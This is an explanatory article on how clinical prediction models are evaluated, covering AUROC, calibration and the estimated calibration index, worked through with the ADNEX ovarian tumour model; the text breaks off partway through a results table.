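# AUROC, the estimated calibration index and relative utility in clinical prediction models, and why good scores can hide unstable individual predictions

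## What a clinical prediction model predicts, and how one is tested

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has a certain condition or will develop it within a certain time. The outcome it predicts, such as a malignant tumour or death within 30 days, is called the event, and the share of patients in a group who have the event is called the prevalence. The model calculates each patient's predicted risk, a number between 0 and 1, from a set of predictors such as age, symptoms, blood tests and scan measurements.

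General practitioners in the UK use one such model, QRISK3, to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and to help decide who should take statins (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*). *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400 models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19. Very few clinical prediction models reach routine practice, partly because their developers used data from too few patients or never tested them properly.

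### From predictors to a predicted risk

Traditional models mostly use logistic regression. The method multiplies each predictor by a weight, adds the results to a starting value, and converts the sum into a probability:

sum = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

predicted risk = e^sum / (1 + e^sum)

The weights come from training data, the records of past patients whose outcomes the researchers know. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete example, a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its training data held 2,188 patients, of whom 135 died. For a 70-year-old man with four abnormal leads on his electrocardiogram, no earlier heart attack, no history of high blood pressure and no sign of heart failure, the sum is −3.48, which converts to a predicted risk of 0.03. If he also arrives with low blood pressure and a fast heartbeat,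 the model adds 1.39 and 0.65, which raises the sum to −1.44 and the predicted risk to 0.19.

Newer methods, such as neural networks and random forests (which average many decision trees), replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function but still output a probability for each patient.

Nobody can check the predicted risk of 0.19 against the man's own outcome, because he will either die within 30 days or survive. The figure describes people like him, so if the model is right, about 19 in 100 patients with the same predictor values would die within 30 days. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that every patient belongs to many groups of similar people, and that a different choice of predictors puts the same patient in a different group with a different risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem,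 and it means that a patient has no single true risk for a model to estimate.

### Training data, internal validation and external validation

Comparing a model's predicted risks with what happened to the patients in its training data overstates the model's accuracy, because the fitting procedure adapts the weights to chance patterns in those records as well as to real ones. Statisticians call this overfitting.

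Collins and colleagues measured how much a model's score is inflated when it is tested on its own training data. They used records from CRASH-2, a trial of 20,207 injured patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They fitted a model with four real predictors and ten noise variables to 500 random samples at each of several sizes between 200 and 10,000 patients. They scored each fitted model with AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. The model scored 0.815 when fitted to all the records. With small samples, the scores ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and were too high on average. The excess shrank as the samples grew and was negligible at very large sizes.

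Internal validation corrects for this using only the data source that produced the model. One method is to hold back a random part of the patients for testing. Collins and colleagues advise against it in most cases, since it leaves too few patients for building the model and too few for judging it. They prefer methods that use every record for both jobs, among them bootstrapping, which works as follows:

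1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. Repeat the whole model-building procedure on that sample.
3. Score the resulting model on the sample and then on the original data. The difference is the optimism.
4. Repeat at least 500 times, average the optimism, and subtract it from the score that the original model earned on its own training data.

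In an external validation, researchers apply the finished model, with its weights unchanged, to patients from another hospital, country or period. This is a harder test, since the new patients may be sicker, or their doctors may measure the predictors differently. Collins and colleagues give the example of the Framingham score for heart disease, which the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended at the time. In an independent external validation, the score's predicted risks were systematically off, and using it brought no net benefit at the treatment thresholds of the day.

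They also warn against the word "validated", which sounds like approval but often means only that somebody ran a validation study, whatever the result. A model's performance varies between places and over time, so no single study can permanently establish whether it is valid.

### What a decision threshold commits a doctor to

A doctor using a prediction model recommends treatment or referral when the predicted risk is at or above a cut-off called the decision threshold.

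Consider a woman who is about to have surgery for an ovarian tumour. If the tumour is malignant, she needs advanced surgery. If it is benign, a smaller, conservative operation is enough, and the advanced one harms her for nothing. Write B for the benefit of advanced surgery when the tumour is malignant and H for its harm when the tumour is benign. For women whose risk of malignancy is p, advanced surgery does more good than harm on average when

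p × B ≥ (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p / (1 − p) ≥ H / B.

At the threshold, the expected benefit of advanced surgery equals its expected harm, so choosing a threshold means choosing a ratio of harm to benefit. A threshold of 0.10 gives a ratio of 0.10/0.90, or 1/9, so the doctor counts the benefit of advanced surgery for a malignant tumour as nine times its harm for a benign one. Among ten women who each have a risk of exactly 0.10, one on average has a malignant tumour, and the doctor accepts nine unnecessary operations for the one that is needed.

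Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use this surgical decision as their running example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the final version in December 2025 as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). A threshold of 0.10 is commonly recommended for ovarian tumours, but others are defensible. Discussions with clinicians from different countries produced a range from 0.05, which allows up to 19 unnecessary operations for each needed one, to 0.40, which allows up to three for every two. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the choice rest on medical grounds. A common statistical shortcut is to choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which gives equal weight to finding the sick and sparing the healthy, although these aims are almost never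 equally important in medicine.

The nine-to-one limit applies to women right at the threshold. Women with much higher predicted risks also have advanced surgery, and far fewer of their operations are unnecessary, so the ratio over a whole group of patients can be much lower.

### The ADNEX model and the 894 women

ADNEX (Assessment of Different NEoplasias in the adneXa) is a model for women with a tumour of the ovary or the tissue around it. The International Ovarian Tumour Analysis group, a research network, developed it from the records of 24 ultrasound centres in ten countries. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues published it in October 2014 in *Evaluating the risk of ovarian cancer before surgery using the ADNEX model*. Barreñada, Ledger and colleagues (2024) reviewed 47 external validations in *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*. They reported that national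 guidelines in Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden include the model and that some manufacturers build it into their ultrasound machines.

ADNEX uses nine predictors. Three are clinical: the woman's age, her blood level of CA-125 (a protein that ovarian cancers often release), and whether she is at a specialised cancer centre. The other six come from the ultrasound scan and describe the tumour's size and structure, along with any fluid in the abdomen. The model gives five probabilities, one for a benign tumour and one for each of four malignant types. The predicted risk of malignancy is the sum of the four malignant probabilities.

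The 2014 paper works through the example of a 55-year-old woman at a cancer centre with a 120 mm mass and a CA-125 level of 42 units per millilitre. The model gives her risks of 0.374, 0.108, 0.084 and 0.110 for the four malignant categories, a total of 0.676. A version of the model without the blood test gives a total of 0.808. Her tumour is the same, but leaving out a predictor places her in a different group of similar women, as the reference class problem predicts. Both totals are far above the 0.10 threshold, so the recommendation doesn't change.

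The developers first fitted ADNEX to data from 3,506 women who joined the study between 1999 and 2007, then tested it on 2,403 who joined between 2009 and 2012. After the model performed well, they refitted it to all 5,909 women. Refitting made the best use of the data but left no patients in the original study for an independent test of the final formula.

*Comparison of the ADNEX and ROMA risk prediction models* (Landolfo, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test on 894 women who had surgery at six hospitals in four countries between 2015 and 2019. Laboratory examination of the tumour tissue determined each diagnosis, and 434 women had a malignant tumour, a prevalence of 49%. Van Calster and colleagues reused these data in their 2024 overview and posted the predicted risks and outcomes for all 894 women online, so anyone can repeat the calculations.

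At a threshold of 0.10, each woman falls into one of four groups:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 0.10 or higher | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) | 578 |
| Predicted risk below 0.10 | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

A surgical team that followed the threshold would have given advanced surgery to 414 of the 434 women who needed it, or 95%, and missed 20. It would also have given advanced surgery to 164 women with benign tumours. That is about two unnecessary advanced operations for every five needed ones, well below the limit of nine to one.

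The threshold identified benign tumours less well here than it had for the developers. It correctly put 64% of women with benign tumours (296 of 460) in the low-risk group, compared with 71% in the developers' own test of 2,403 women from 2009 to 2012. The share of malignant tumours above the threshold fell only slightly, from 96.5% to 95%.

### A score for the group and a number for the patient

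The four counts describe the 894 women as a group, as do three scores that researchers can compute from the same data. AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients, the estimated calibration index measures how closely predicted risks match observed rates, and relative utility measures how much benefit comes from the resulting decisions. A woman and her doctor act on her own predicted risk. With this threshold, a risk of 0.12 points to advanced surgery and a risk of 0.08 to the conservative operation. ADNEX put 710 of 894 other women on the correct side of the threshold, but that doesn't show whether another model of the same quality would have put this woman on the same side.

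Suppose two teams each collect the records of 400 women from the same hospitals and build a model in the same way. The two samples include different women by chance, so the models' weights differ somewhat. For one new patient, the first model predicts a risk of 0.07 and the second predicts 0.15, so whether she has the operation depends on which model her hospital uses.

Individual instability is the variation in one patient's predicted risk across models that could equally well have been built. The predictions can vary because the models are developed on different samples of patients, or because competent researchers make different choices, such as which statistical method to use or how to fill in a missing blood test result.

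Instability is different from uncertainty about what will happen to a patient. Even the best possible model might give a woman with a tumour a risk of 0.10, and she could then have the predicted outcome or not without any fault in the model. Instability means that another reasonable model might have given her a risk of 0.04 or 0.25.

Most models don't show a doctor how uncertain an individual prediction is. In their 2025 article, Riley and colleagues describe an exception, the CRASH calculator for patients with a traumatic brain injury. For a hypothetical 54-year-old, it gives a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. Every value in that range is a high risk, so a doctor can use the estimate with some confidence. If the interval had run from 0.081 to 0.891, they argue, it would be doubtful whether the model could guide a decision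 for that patient.

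## AUROC and how well a model ranks patients

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. To calculate it, researchers pair every patient who had the event with every patient who did not, and find the share of pairs in which the patient with the event has the higher risk. Many papers call it the c-statistic or the AUC.

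### Counting pairs

For example, a model might predict risks of 0.8 and 0.4 for two patients who had the event, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 for three who did not. Matching each patient who had the event with each who did not gives six pairs, and the model ranks a pair correctly if it gave the patient who had the event the higher risk. The patient at 0.8 ranks above all three patients without the event, and the patient at 0.4 ranks above two of them. The model ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half. Random ranking gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking gives 1.

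In the ADNEX validation, the 434 malignant and 460 benign tumours form 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign tumour. Van Calster and colleagues calculated an AUROC of 0.911, so ADNEX ranked about 181,900 of these pairs correctly and about 17,800 wrongly. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples from the 894 women and calculated the AUROC in each. The middle 95% of the results gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.894 to 0.927.

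The number of correctly ranked pairs is also the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which statisticians use to test whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. Ranks give the number without any need to compare the pairs one by one. Number the five patients from the lowest predicted risk (1) to the highest (5). The two with the event have ranks 3 and 5, which add up to 8. The lowest ranks that two patients could have are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, and 8 − 3 gives the five correct pairs. In general, with n₁ patients who had the event and n₀ who did not:

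U = (sum of the ranks of patients with the event) − n₁(n₁ + 1)/2

AUROC = U / (n₁ × n₀)

Once the patients are in order, the predicted risks themselves drop out of the calculation.

### The ROC curve

The full name, area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, comes from a graph that gives the same number. At any decision threshold, a model's sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold. Its specificity is the share of patients without the event whose predicted risk is below it. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity, the share of patients without the event whom the model wrongly puts at or above the threshold, for every possible threshold. For the five patients the points are:

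| Threshold | 1 − specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The curve has a height of 1/2 over the first third of the horizontal axis and 1 over the rest. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6, the same as the share of correct pairs. They are equal because each patient without the event accounts for a vertical strip a third of the axis wide, and the strip's height is the share of patients with the event who rank above that patient. Adding up the areas of the strips therefore gives the share of correct pairs.

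The ADNEX counts at the 0.10 threshold give one point on the model's ROC curve, with a 1 − specificity of 0.357 and a sensitivity of 0.954. The area under the curve also depends on every other threshold, including 0.90, which is far above the range clinicians consider reasonable for this decision.

### Why no AUROC value marks a model as useful

If a programming error divided every ADNEX risk by 100, the order of the women would not change and AUROC would still be 0.911. The 55-year-old woman's total risk would drop from 0.676 to 0.00676. No woman's risk could exceed 0.01, so all 894 would fall below the 0.10 threshold, and a surgical team following the model would give the conservative operation to all 434 women with malignant tumours. Van Calster and colleagues use this example to show why they call AUROC only "semi-proper". On average, no model can have a higher AUROC than one that gives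 the correct probabilities, but a model that gives badly wrong probabilities can have the same AUROC.

Van Calster and colleagues also made a milder change, recalibrating ADNEX by putting every predicted risk through a single formula to bring the risks closer to the rates seen in these women. AUROC remained 0.911, because the formula kept the women in the same order. But more women were now at or above the 0.10 threshold for advanced surgery. The number with benign tumours rose from 164 to about 269, and the number with malignant tumours rose from 414 to about 427. Individual risks can also shift unevenly with little effect on AUROC, as experiments with heart attack data show.

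Even with good risks, the same AUROC can belong to models that suit different decisions. Suppose that two models rank the same five patients, from highest to lowest predicted risk, as follows:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | no event | event | event | no event | no event |
| Model B | event | no event | no event | event | no event |

Each model gets two of the six pairs wrong, so both have an AUROC of 0.67. If missing a patient with the event is the worse mistake, doctors will want to treat both patients who have it. This requires treating the top three patients under model A, one of them unnecessarily, and the top four under model B, two of them unnecessarily, so model A is better. If the treatment is dangerous and doctors want to give it only to the one patient most likely to need it, model B is better, because its top patient has the event and model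 A's does not. The choice between the models depends on the harm of each kind of mistake, which AUROC doesn't measure.

Van Calster and colleagues therefore hold that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful, whether the event is common or rare. They still include AUROC among the few measures that every validation study should report, because a model that can't separate patients with the event from those without it is of little use for any decision. A low value is also a reason for developers to look for better predictors.

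AUROC is better suited to comparing models, as long as researchers calculate it on the same patients. *Head-to-head comparison of the RMI and ADNEX models* compares ADNEX with the older Risk of Malignancy Index in this way. In its meta-analyses, which pool the results of several validation studies, the AUROC among women who had surgery was 0.92 for ADNEX and 0.85 to 0.87 for the older index.

### The dispute over rare events

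Many researchers believe that AUROC makes models look too good when few patients have the event. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, using two groups of 20 people. Ten people in the first group have the event, and five in the second. A test has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6 in both groups, so a ROC curve would show the same point for each. In the first group, the test flags six people with the event and four without, so its precision (the share of flagged people who have the event, also called positive predictive value) is 60%. In the second, it flags three with the event and six without, so its precision is 33%.

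The drop is much steeper for rarer events. Of the 578 women whose ADNEX risk estimate was at or above the 0.10 threshold, 72% had a malignant tumour. If sensitivity and specificity were the same in a population where one woman in 100 had a malignant tumour, fewer than three in 100 flagged women would have one.

Saito and Rehmsmeier recommend the precision-recall curve instead of the ROC curve. It plots precision, the share of flagged patients who will have the event, against sensitivity, also called recall, for every threshold. A model that ranks patients at random has an AUROC of 0.5, but its area under the precision-recall curve equals the prevalence, which is 0.5 when half the patients have the event and 0.09 when there are ten patients without it for each one with it. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that readers of a ROC curve easily take high specificity to mean few false alarms, whereas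 readers of a precision-recall curve can see the precision directly.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, replied with simulations. They tested three models of differing skill on 10,000 artificial cases, of which 50%, 10% or 1% had the event, and repeated this 1,000 times. Each model's typical AUROC was the same at all three prevalences, but its precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the prevalence from the precision-recall area, or dividing the area by the prevalence, did not remove its dependence on prevalence. They conclude that AUROC measures a model's skill separately from prevalence, and that the precision-recall area describes the model on one particular dataset. They trace the opposite belief to a passing remark by Davis and Goadrich, who supported it with intuition and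 no numerical test.

A second reply is that AUROC and the precision-recall area weight ranking mistakes differently. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved that when a patient without the event is ranked just above a patient with it, swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits decisions in which false alarms are especially harmful, whether or not the event is rare. When a missed case is the worse error, as in ovarian cancer, the most important mistakes are among patients with low predicted risks, and these affect the precision-recall area least.

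A common way to approximate the precision-recall area is to average the precision at the position of each patient with the event. For model A above, this gives (1/2 + 2/3)/2, or 0.58, and for model B it gives (1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. Model B scores higher, although model A is the better choice for doctors who must not miss a case.

McDermott and colleagues also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups of patients in whom the event is more common. In one simulation, they combined two groups, with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose among small random changes to the ranking. When they chose the changes that most increased the precision-recall area, the ranking improved in the higher-prevalence group and got worse in the other. When they chose by AUROC, it improved in both. Their results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, and fitted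 the theory better where the prevalences were further apart.

Van Calster and colleagues object to the precision-recall area on medical grounds. Precision and recall leave out the true negatives, such as the 296 women with benign tumours whom ADNEX put below the threshold, and sparing these women an unnecessary operation is one reason to use the model. The area also mixes ranking with prevalence and, indirectly, with unstated assumptions about how harmful different mistakes are. In the ADNEX data, where about half the women had malignant tumours, the precision-recall area is 0.895, and using it instead of AUROC makes little difference.

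Critics of the precision-recall area disagree about what to use when only the top of the ranking matters. Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC, the area under only the part of the ROC curve with few false positives. Van Calster and colleagues advise against partial areas too, because the lowest acceptable sensitivity or specificity depends on the prevalence, and fixing that minimum in advance has no basis in decision theory.

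Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a model with a high AUROC can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare, and a hospital needs to know this before it adopts one. But the hospital needs the precision at its own decision threshold and among its own patients. The area under the precision-recall curve doesn't provide that, because it combines all thresholds. It also lacks the main advantage of AUROC, which stays the same when only the prevalence changes.

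### How much AUROC varies between validation studies

The interval from 0.894 to 0.927 for ADNEX accounts only for chance in which women joined the study, not for differences between hospitals. Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, measured how large such differences are for models of cardiovascular disease.

They used a registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston that lists cardiovascular prediction models published between 1990 and early 2015, along with later external validations by other researchers. They analysed 469 models with a total of 1,603 external validations. Just over half of the models (239) had only one external validation, and 69 had five or more.

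The AUROCs from two validations of one model can differ by chance or because the model really ranks patients better in one setting than in the other. A random-effects meta-analysis separates the two. It assumes that the true AUROC in each setting varies around the model's own average with a standard deviation of τ (tau). The range in which the true AUROC in a new setting should fall 95% of the time, called the prediction interval, is then

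average AUROC ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²)

where s is the standard error of the average. Further validations shrink s towards zero but have no effect on the size of τ.

One or two validations are too few to estimate τ for a single model, so van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated its distribution across all 469 models, which had a mean of 0.055 and a standard deviation of 0.015. With a τ of 0.05, the prediction interval extends at least 0.1 either side of the average, however many validations there are. For a model with an average AUROC of 0.7, the interval would cover at least 0.6 to 0.8. Van Leeuwen and colleagues loosely describe values below 0.6 as poor and above 0.8 as quite good, so the model's performance could be anywhere from close to poor to close to quite good, depending on the hospital.

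*Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, a 2024 preprint, follows two models in detail. One of them, CRUSADE, predicts major bleeding in patients with a certain type of heart attack. Its first external validation gave an AUROC of 0.82, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 0.87. On its own, that looks like solid evidence that the model ranks patients well. Eight more validations followed, and the nine results ranged from 0.51 to 0.82. The average was 0.69, and its confidence interval, from 0.63 to 0.76, lies entirely below the interval from the first validation. The prediction interval for a new setting ran from 0.5, which is no better than chance, to 0.89.

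The other model, EuroSCORE, is for patients having major heart surgery and had 83 external validations. As these accumulated, the confidence interval for its average AUROC kept narrowing, but the prediction interval for its AUROC at a new hospital levelled off while still wide.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues also tested the usual statistical methods by calculating a 95% prediction interval from the first few validations of each model and checking whether the next validation fell inside it. With only one earlier validation, the usual methods have to set τ to zero, and the next result fell outside the interval far more than 5% of the time. When they set τ to 0.055, close to 95% of the next results fell inside. The confidence interval from a single validation study is therefore much too narrow as a guide to how the model will perform elsewhere.

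A model's AUROC can differ between settings because the mix of patients differs. Ranking is easier when patients vary widely, and if all the patients in a hospital had identical predictor values, even a perfectly correct model would have an AUROC of 0.5. The link between predictors and outcome may also differ, for instance because doctors treat patients differently or measure the predictors in another way. In earlier work, some of the same researchers validated published cardiovascular models 158 times on data from randomised trials, which usually admit a narrower range of patients. The typical AUROC fell from 0.76 at development to 0.64, and the narrower mix of patients accounted for about half of the fall.

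AUROC can also vary within one population. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) estimated how well a model ranks patients with particular characteristics, then split the patients into two halves by that estimate. The halves had significantly different AUROCs.

The figures from the Tufts registry may overstate how much AUROC varies for diagnostic models such as ADNEX. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) gives reasons to expect AUROC to vary more for models that predict a future event than for models that detect an existing disease. Only 16 of the 1,170 validations that the paper draws from the registry are of diagnostic models, so the registry provides little evidence about them.

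Barreñada and colleagues pooled 21 studies of the version of ADNEX that includes the blood test, covering 9,202 tumours at 43 centres in 18 countries. The average AUROC was 0.93 (confidence interval 0.92 to 0.94), and the prediction interval for a new centre was 0.85 to 0.98. They rated 91% of the ADNEX validations they reviewed as at high risk of bias, mostly because the researchers had excluded patients with missing data, had too few patients or had not checked calibration. The average was still 0.93 when they used only the studies at low risk of bias. A hospital adopting ADNEX can therefore expect it to rank women well, though its AUROC may be noticeably higher or lower than the 0.911 found among the 894 women.

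## The estimated calibration index and whether risks match observed rates

Calibration is the agreement between a model's predicted risks and the rates at which the event occurs. AUROC doesn't measure it. The estimated calibration index (ECI) summarizes a model's miscalibration as one number, where 0 is best. How much a low ECI guarantees depends on how strict a definition of calibration it tests.

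### Four levels of calibration

In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equals the prevalence. Researchers check it with the observed/expected ratio, the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. The ADNEX risks of the 894 women add up to about 353 malignant tumours, but 434 women had one. The ratio is 1.23 (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.29), so the risks were too low on average. A model that gave all 894 women a risk of 0.49 would have mean calibration without helping anyone.

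Weak calibration also requires the predicted risks to have the right spread. To check this, researchers fit a logistic regression to the validation patients with a single predictor, the log-odds of the predicted risk p, which is ln(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The weight b is the calibration slope, which should be 1. Overfitted models usually have a slope below 1 because their predicted risks are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and a = 0, the event rate would be 0.75 among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9 and 0.25 among those with a predicted risk of 0.1. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1. It should be 0, and a positive value means the predicted risks are too low on average. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (0.83 to 1.05), so the spread of its risks was about right, but its intercept was 0.81. Adding 0.81 to the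 log-odds turns a predicted risk of 0.10 into 0.20.

A standard logistic regression always has weak calibration on its own training data, meaning a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, even when its formula is wrong. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a model that used the biomarker's plain value. The model had weak calibration, but its predicted risks did not match the observed rates across the range.

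Moderate calibration means that among patients with a predicted risk of x, a share x have the event, for every value of x. This is what most people mean by calibration, and the ECI tests for it.

Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to equal the event rate for every combination of predictor values. Among women with a predicted risk of 0.20, the older ones might have a true rate of 0.30 and the younger ones 0.10. If the two groups were the same size, their combined rate would be 0.20, as moderate calibration requires, but the prediction would be too low for the older women and too high for the younger ones.

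### Why strong calibration is out of reach

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues call strong calibration utopian, because it requires predicted risks to match observed rates for every combination of predictor values. They simulated patients with four predictors, each with three possible values, which gives 81 combinations. They then fitted a logistic model with the correct formula, which researchers don't know in practice. When they validated a model on 100 patients, many combinations contained a single patient, so their observed rates were either 0 or 1. With 10,000 patients for development and another 10,000 for validation, the observed rates for the combinations still didn't match the predicted risks. They matched almost perfectly only with 10 million patients for each step.

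Developers of a real model may choose the wrong type of model, and they would have to include every curved effect and every interaction between predictors in its correct form for the risks to match observed rates at every combination of predictor values. That match is also hard to check. Age and CA-125 are continuous, so almost every woman in the ADNEX data has her own combination of values, and no one can calculate an event rate from one woman.

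Researchers can check calibration in more detail by drawing a separate curve for each subgroup, as Van Calster and colleagues did for women before and after menopause. But narrower subgroups soon have too few patients to give reliable observed rates.

Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues advise developers to aim for moderate rather than strong calibration, because attempting strong calibration encourages complicated models that overfit. They prove that moderate calibration prevents harm in the sense that decisions based on the model are, on average, at least as good as treating everyone or treating no one. Decisions based on a strongly calibrated model can be better still.

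A model can therefore have an ideal ECI and still give many patients the wrong risk. Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, simulated 200,000 patients with known true risks and fitted several types of model. Two had an ECI of 0.000, but the risks from one, which was of the correct type, typically differed from the true risks by 0.002, while those from the other typically differed by 0.063. Only a simulation can show this difference, because nobody knows the true risks of real patients. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), another simulation study, reports both a calibration index for the group and the average distance between each patient's predicted and true risk.

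### Drawing the calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the observed event rate against the predicted risk, so the curve of a moderately calibrated model follows the diagonal. Where the curve is above the diagonal, the predicted risks are too low. The curve of an overfitted model is typically above the diagonal at low risks and below it at high ones.

Each patient either has the event or doesn't, so researchers estimate event rates by combining patients with similar predicted risks. The older way is to sort the patients by predicted risk, cut them into ten equal groups and plot each group's event rate against its average predicted risk. The plot depends on where the cuts fall, and one group can include patients with quite different risks.

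The alternative is a smoother, which fits a flexible curve through the individual outcomes. Loess is a common choice. To estimate the event rate at a predicted risk of 0.20, loess fits a simple curve to the outcomes of the patients whose risks are nearest to 0.20, giving the closest patients the most weight. It repeats this at other risks and joins the estimates. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a widely used setting in which each local fit uses 75% of the patients and a quadratic curve. Splines, which join several short curves end to end, are another option.

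For ADNEX, the loess curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal. The risks were too low at nearly every level, not just on average.

### Calculating the ECI

The ECI measures how far the calibration curve is from the diagonal. The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit a smooth calibration curve to the validation patients.
2. For each patient i, read off the height of the curve at that patient's predicted risk pᵢ. This is the observed rate oᵢ for patients with that risk.
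3. Square the difference between pᵢ and oᵢ.
4. Average the squares over all N patients.

raw ECI = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Suppose that a model gives only three different risks, and that they are all too low:

| Share of patients | Predicted risk | Observed rate | Squared distance | Share × squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.0009 | 0.00045 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.0025 | 0.00075 |
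| 20% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.00200 |

The last column adds up to a raw ECI of 0.0032. Its square root, 0.057, is a typical distance between predicted risk and observed rate. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the 20% of patients with the largest errors account for more than 60% of the total.

Squaring also removes the direction of the errors. If the observed rates were 0.02, 0.15 and 0.50, the risks would be too high by the same amounts and the raw ECI would again be 0.0032, but the consequences for patients could be very different. With a decision threshold of 0.22, a doctor would not treat the patients with a predicted risk of 0.20. If their event rate is 0.25, the doctor has made the wrong decision for 30% of all patients. If it is 0.15, the doctor has made the right decision for every group.

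### Three scales for one index

Published ECI values are hard to compare because researchers put the index on different scales.

*A spline-based tool to assess and visualize the calibration* (Van Hoorde, Van Huffel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the index for models that predict several outcomes at once. This version runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the model was certain of one outcome for every patient and a different outcome always occurred. For a yes-or-no event, it equals the raw ECI multiplied by 100, so the example has an ECI of 0.32 on this scale.

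No real model comes near 100, so Edlinger and colleagues proposed a scale on which 1 represents a model with no predictive ability. This version is often described, including in the main text of Van Calster and colleagues' overview, as the ECI divided by that of a null model, which predicts the prevalence for everyone. Taken literally, this would mean dividing by 0, because the null model is perfectly calibrated at the only risk it predicts. If 25.5% of patients have the event, for example, it gives every patient a risk of 0.255, and its raw ECI is 0.

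The formula that both papers print is different:

rescaled ECI = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)² / Σ (pᵢ − prevalence)²

The denominator is the value the numerator would have if the model's predicted risks had nothing to do with the outcome. The observed rate would then equal the prevalence at every predicted risk, and the calibration curve would be flat. In the example, the prevalence is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.255. The average squared distance of the predicted risks from 0.255 is 0.0457, so the rescaled ECI is 0.0032/0.0457, or 0.070. It is also 0.070 when every error is reversed, so it still doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low.

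Dividing by this quantity makes the index depend on how widely the predicted risks are spread. In a simulation, Van Calster and colleagues distorted a correct model in several ways. Adding 0.75 to the log-odds made the risks too high by 0.145 on average, and subtracting 1 made them too low by 0.148. Although these average errors are nearly identical, the rescaled ECI was 0.354 when the risks were too high and 0.711 when they were too low. The main reason is that subtracting 1 narrowed the range of risks and moved them closer to 0, which made the denominator smaller.

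A reader who mistakes the scale will misjudge the typical error by a factor of ten. An ECI of 0.105 corresponds to a typical error of 0.32 if it is a raw value, and of 0.03 if it is on the scale from 0 to 100. R-universe's *Package 'pmcalibration'*, the manual for a program that calculates calibration measures, defines the ECI as the average squared difference, but according to a worked example on RDocumentation, a website of software manuals, the program multiplies the result by 100. Sometimes readers have to deduce the scale. The instructions for a similar program, CalibrationCurves, on the software archive CRAN show an ECI of 0.32 for a model whose largest distance from the diagonal is 0.083. The average squared distance can't exceed 0.083², or 0.007, so the program must have multiplied by 100.

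The machine learning paper *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) uses ECI in yet another sense, for a set of five indices with separate ones for overconfidence and underconfidence.

### ADNEX before and after recalibration

Van Calster and colleagues reported the rescaled ECI for ADNEX before and after recalibration. They recalibrated the model by fitting the equation used to check weak calibration, with both a and b free, and replacing each woman's risk with the one the equation gave.

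| | Original risks | Recalibrated risks |
|---|---|---|
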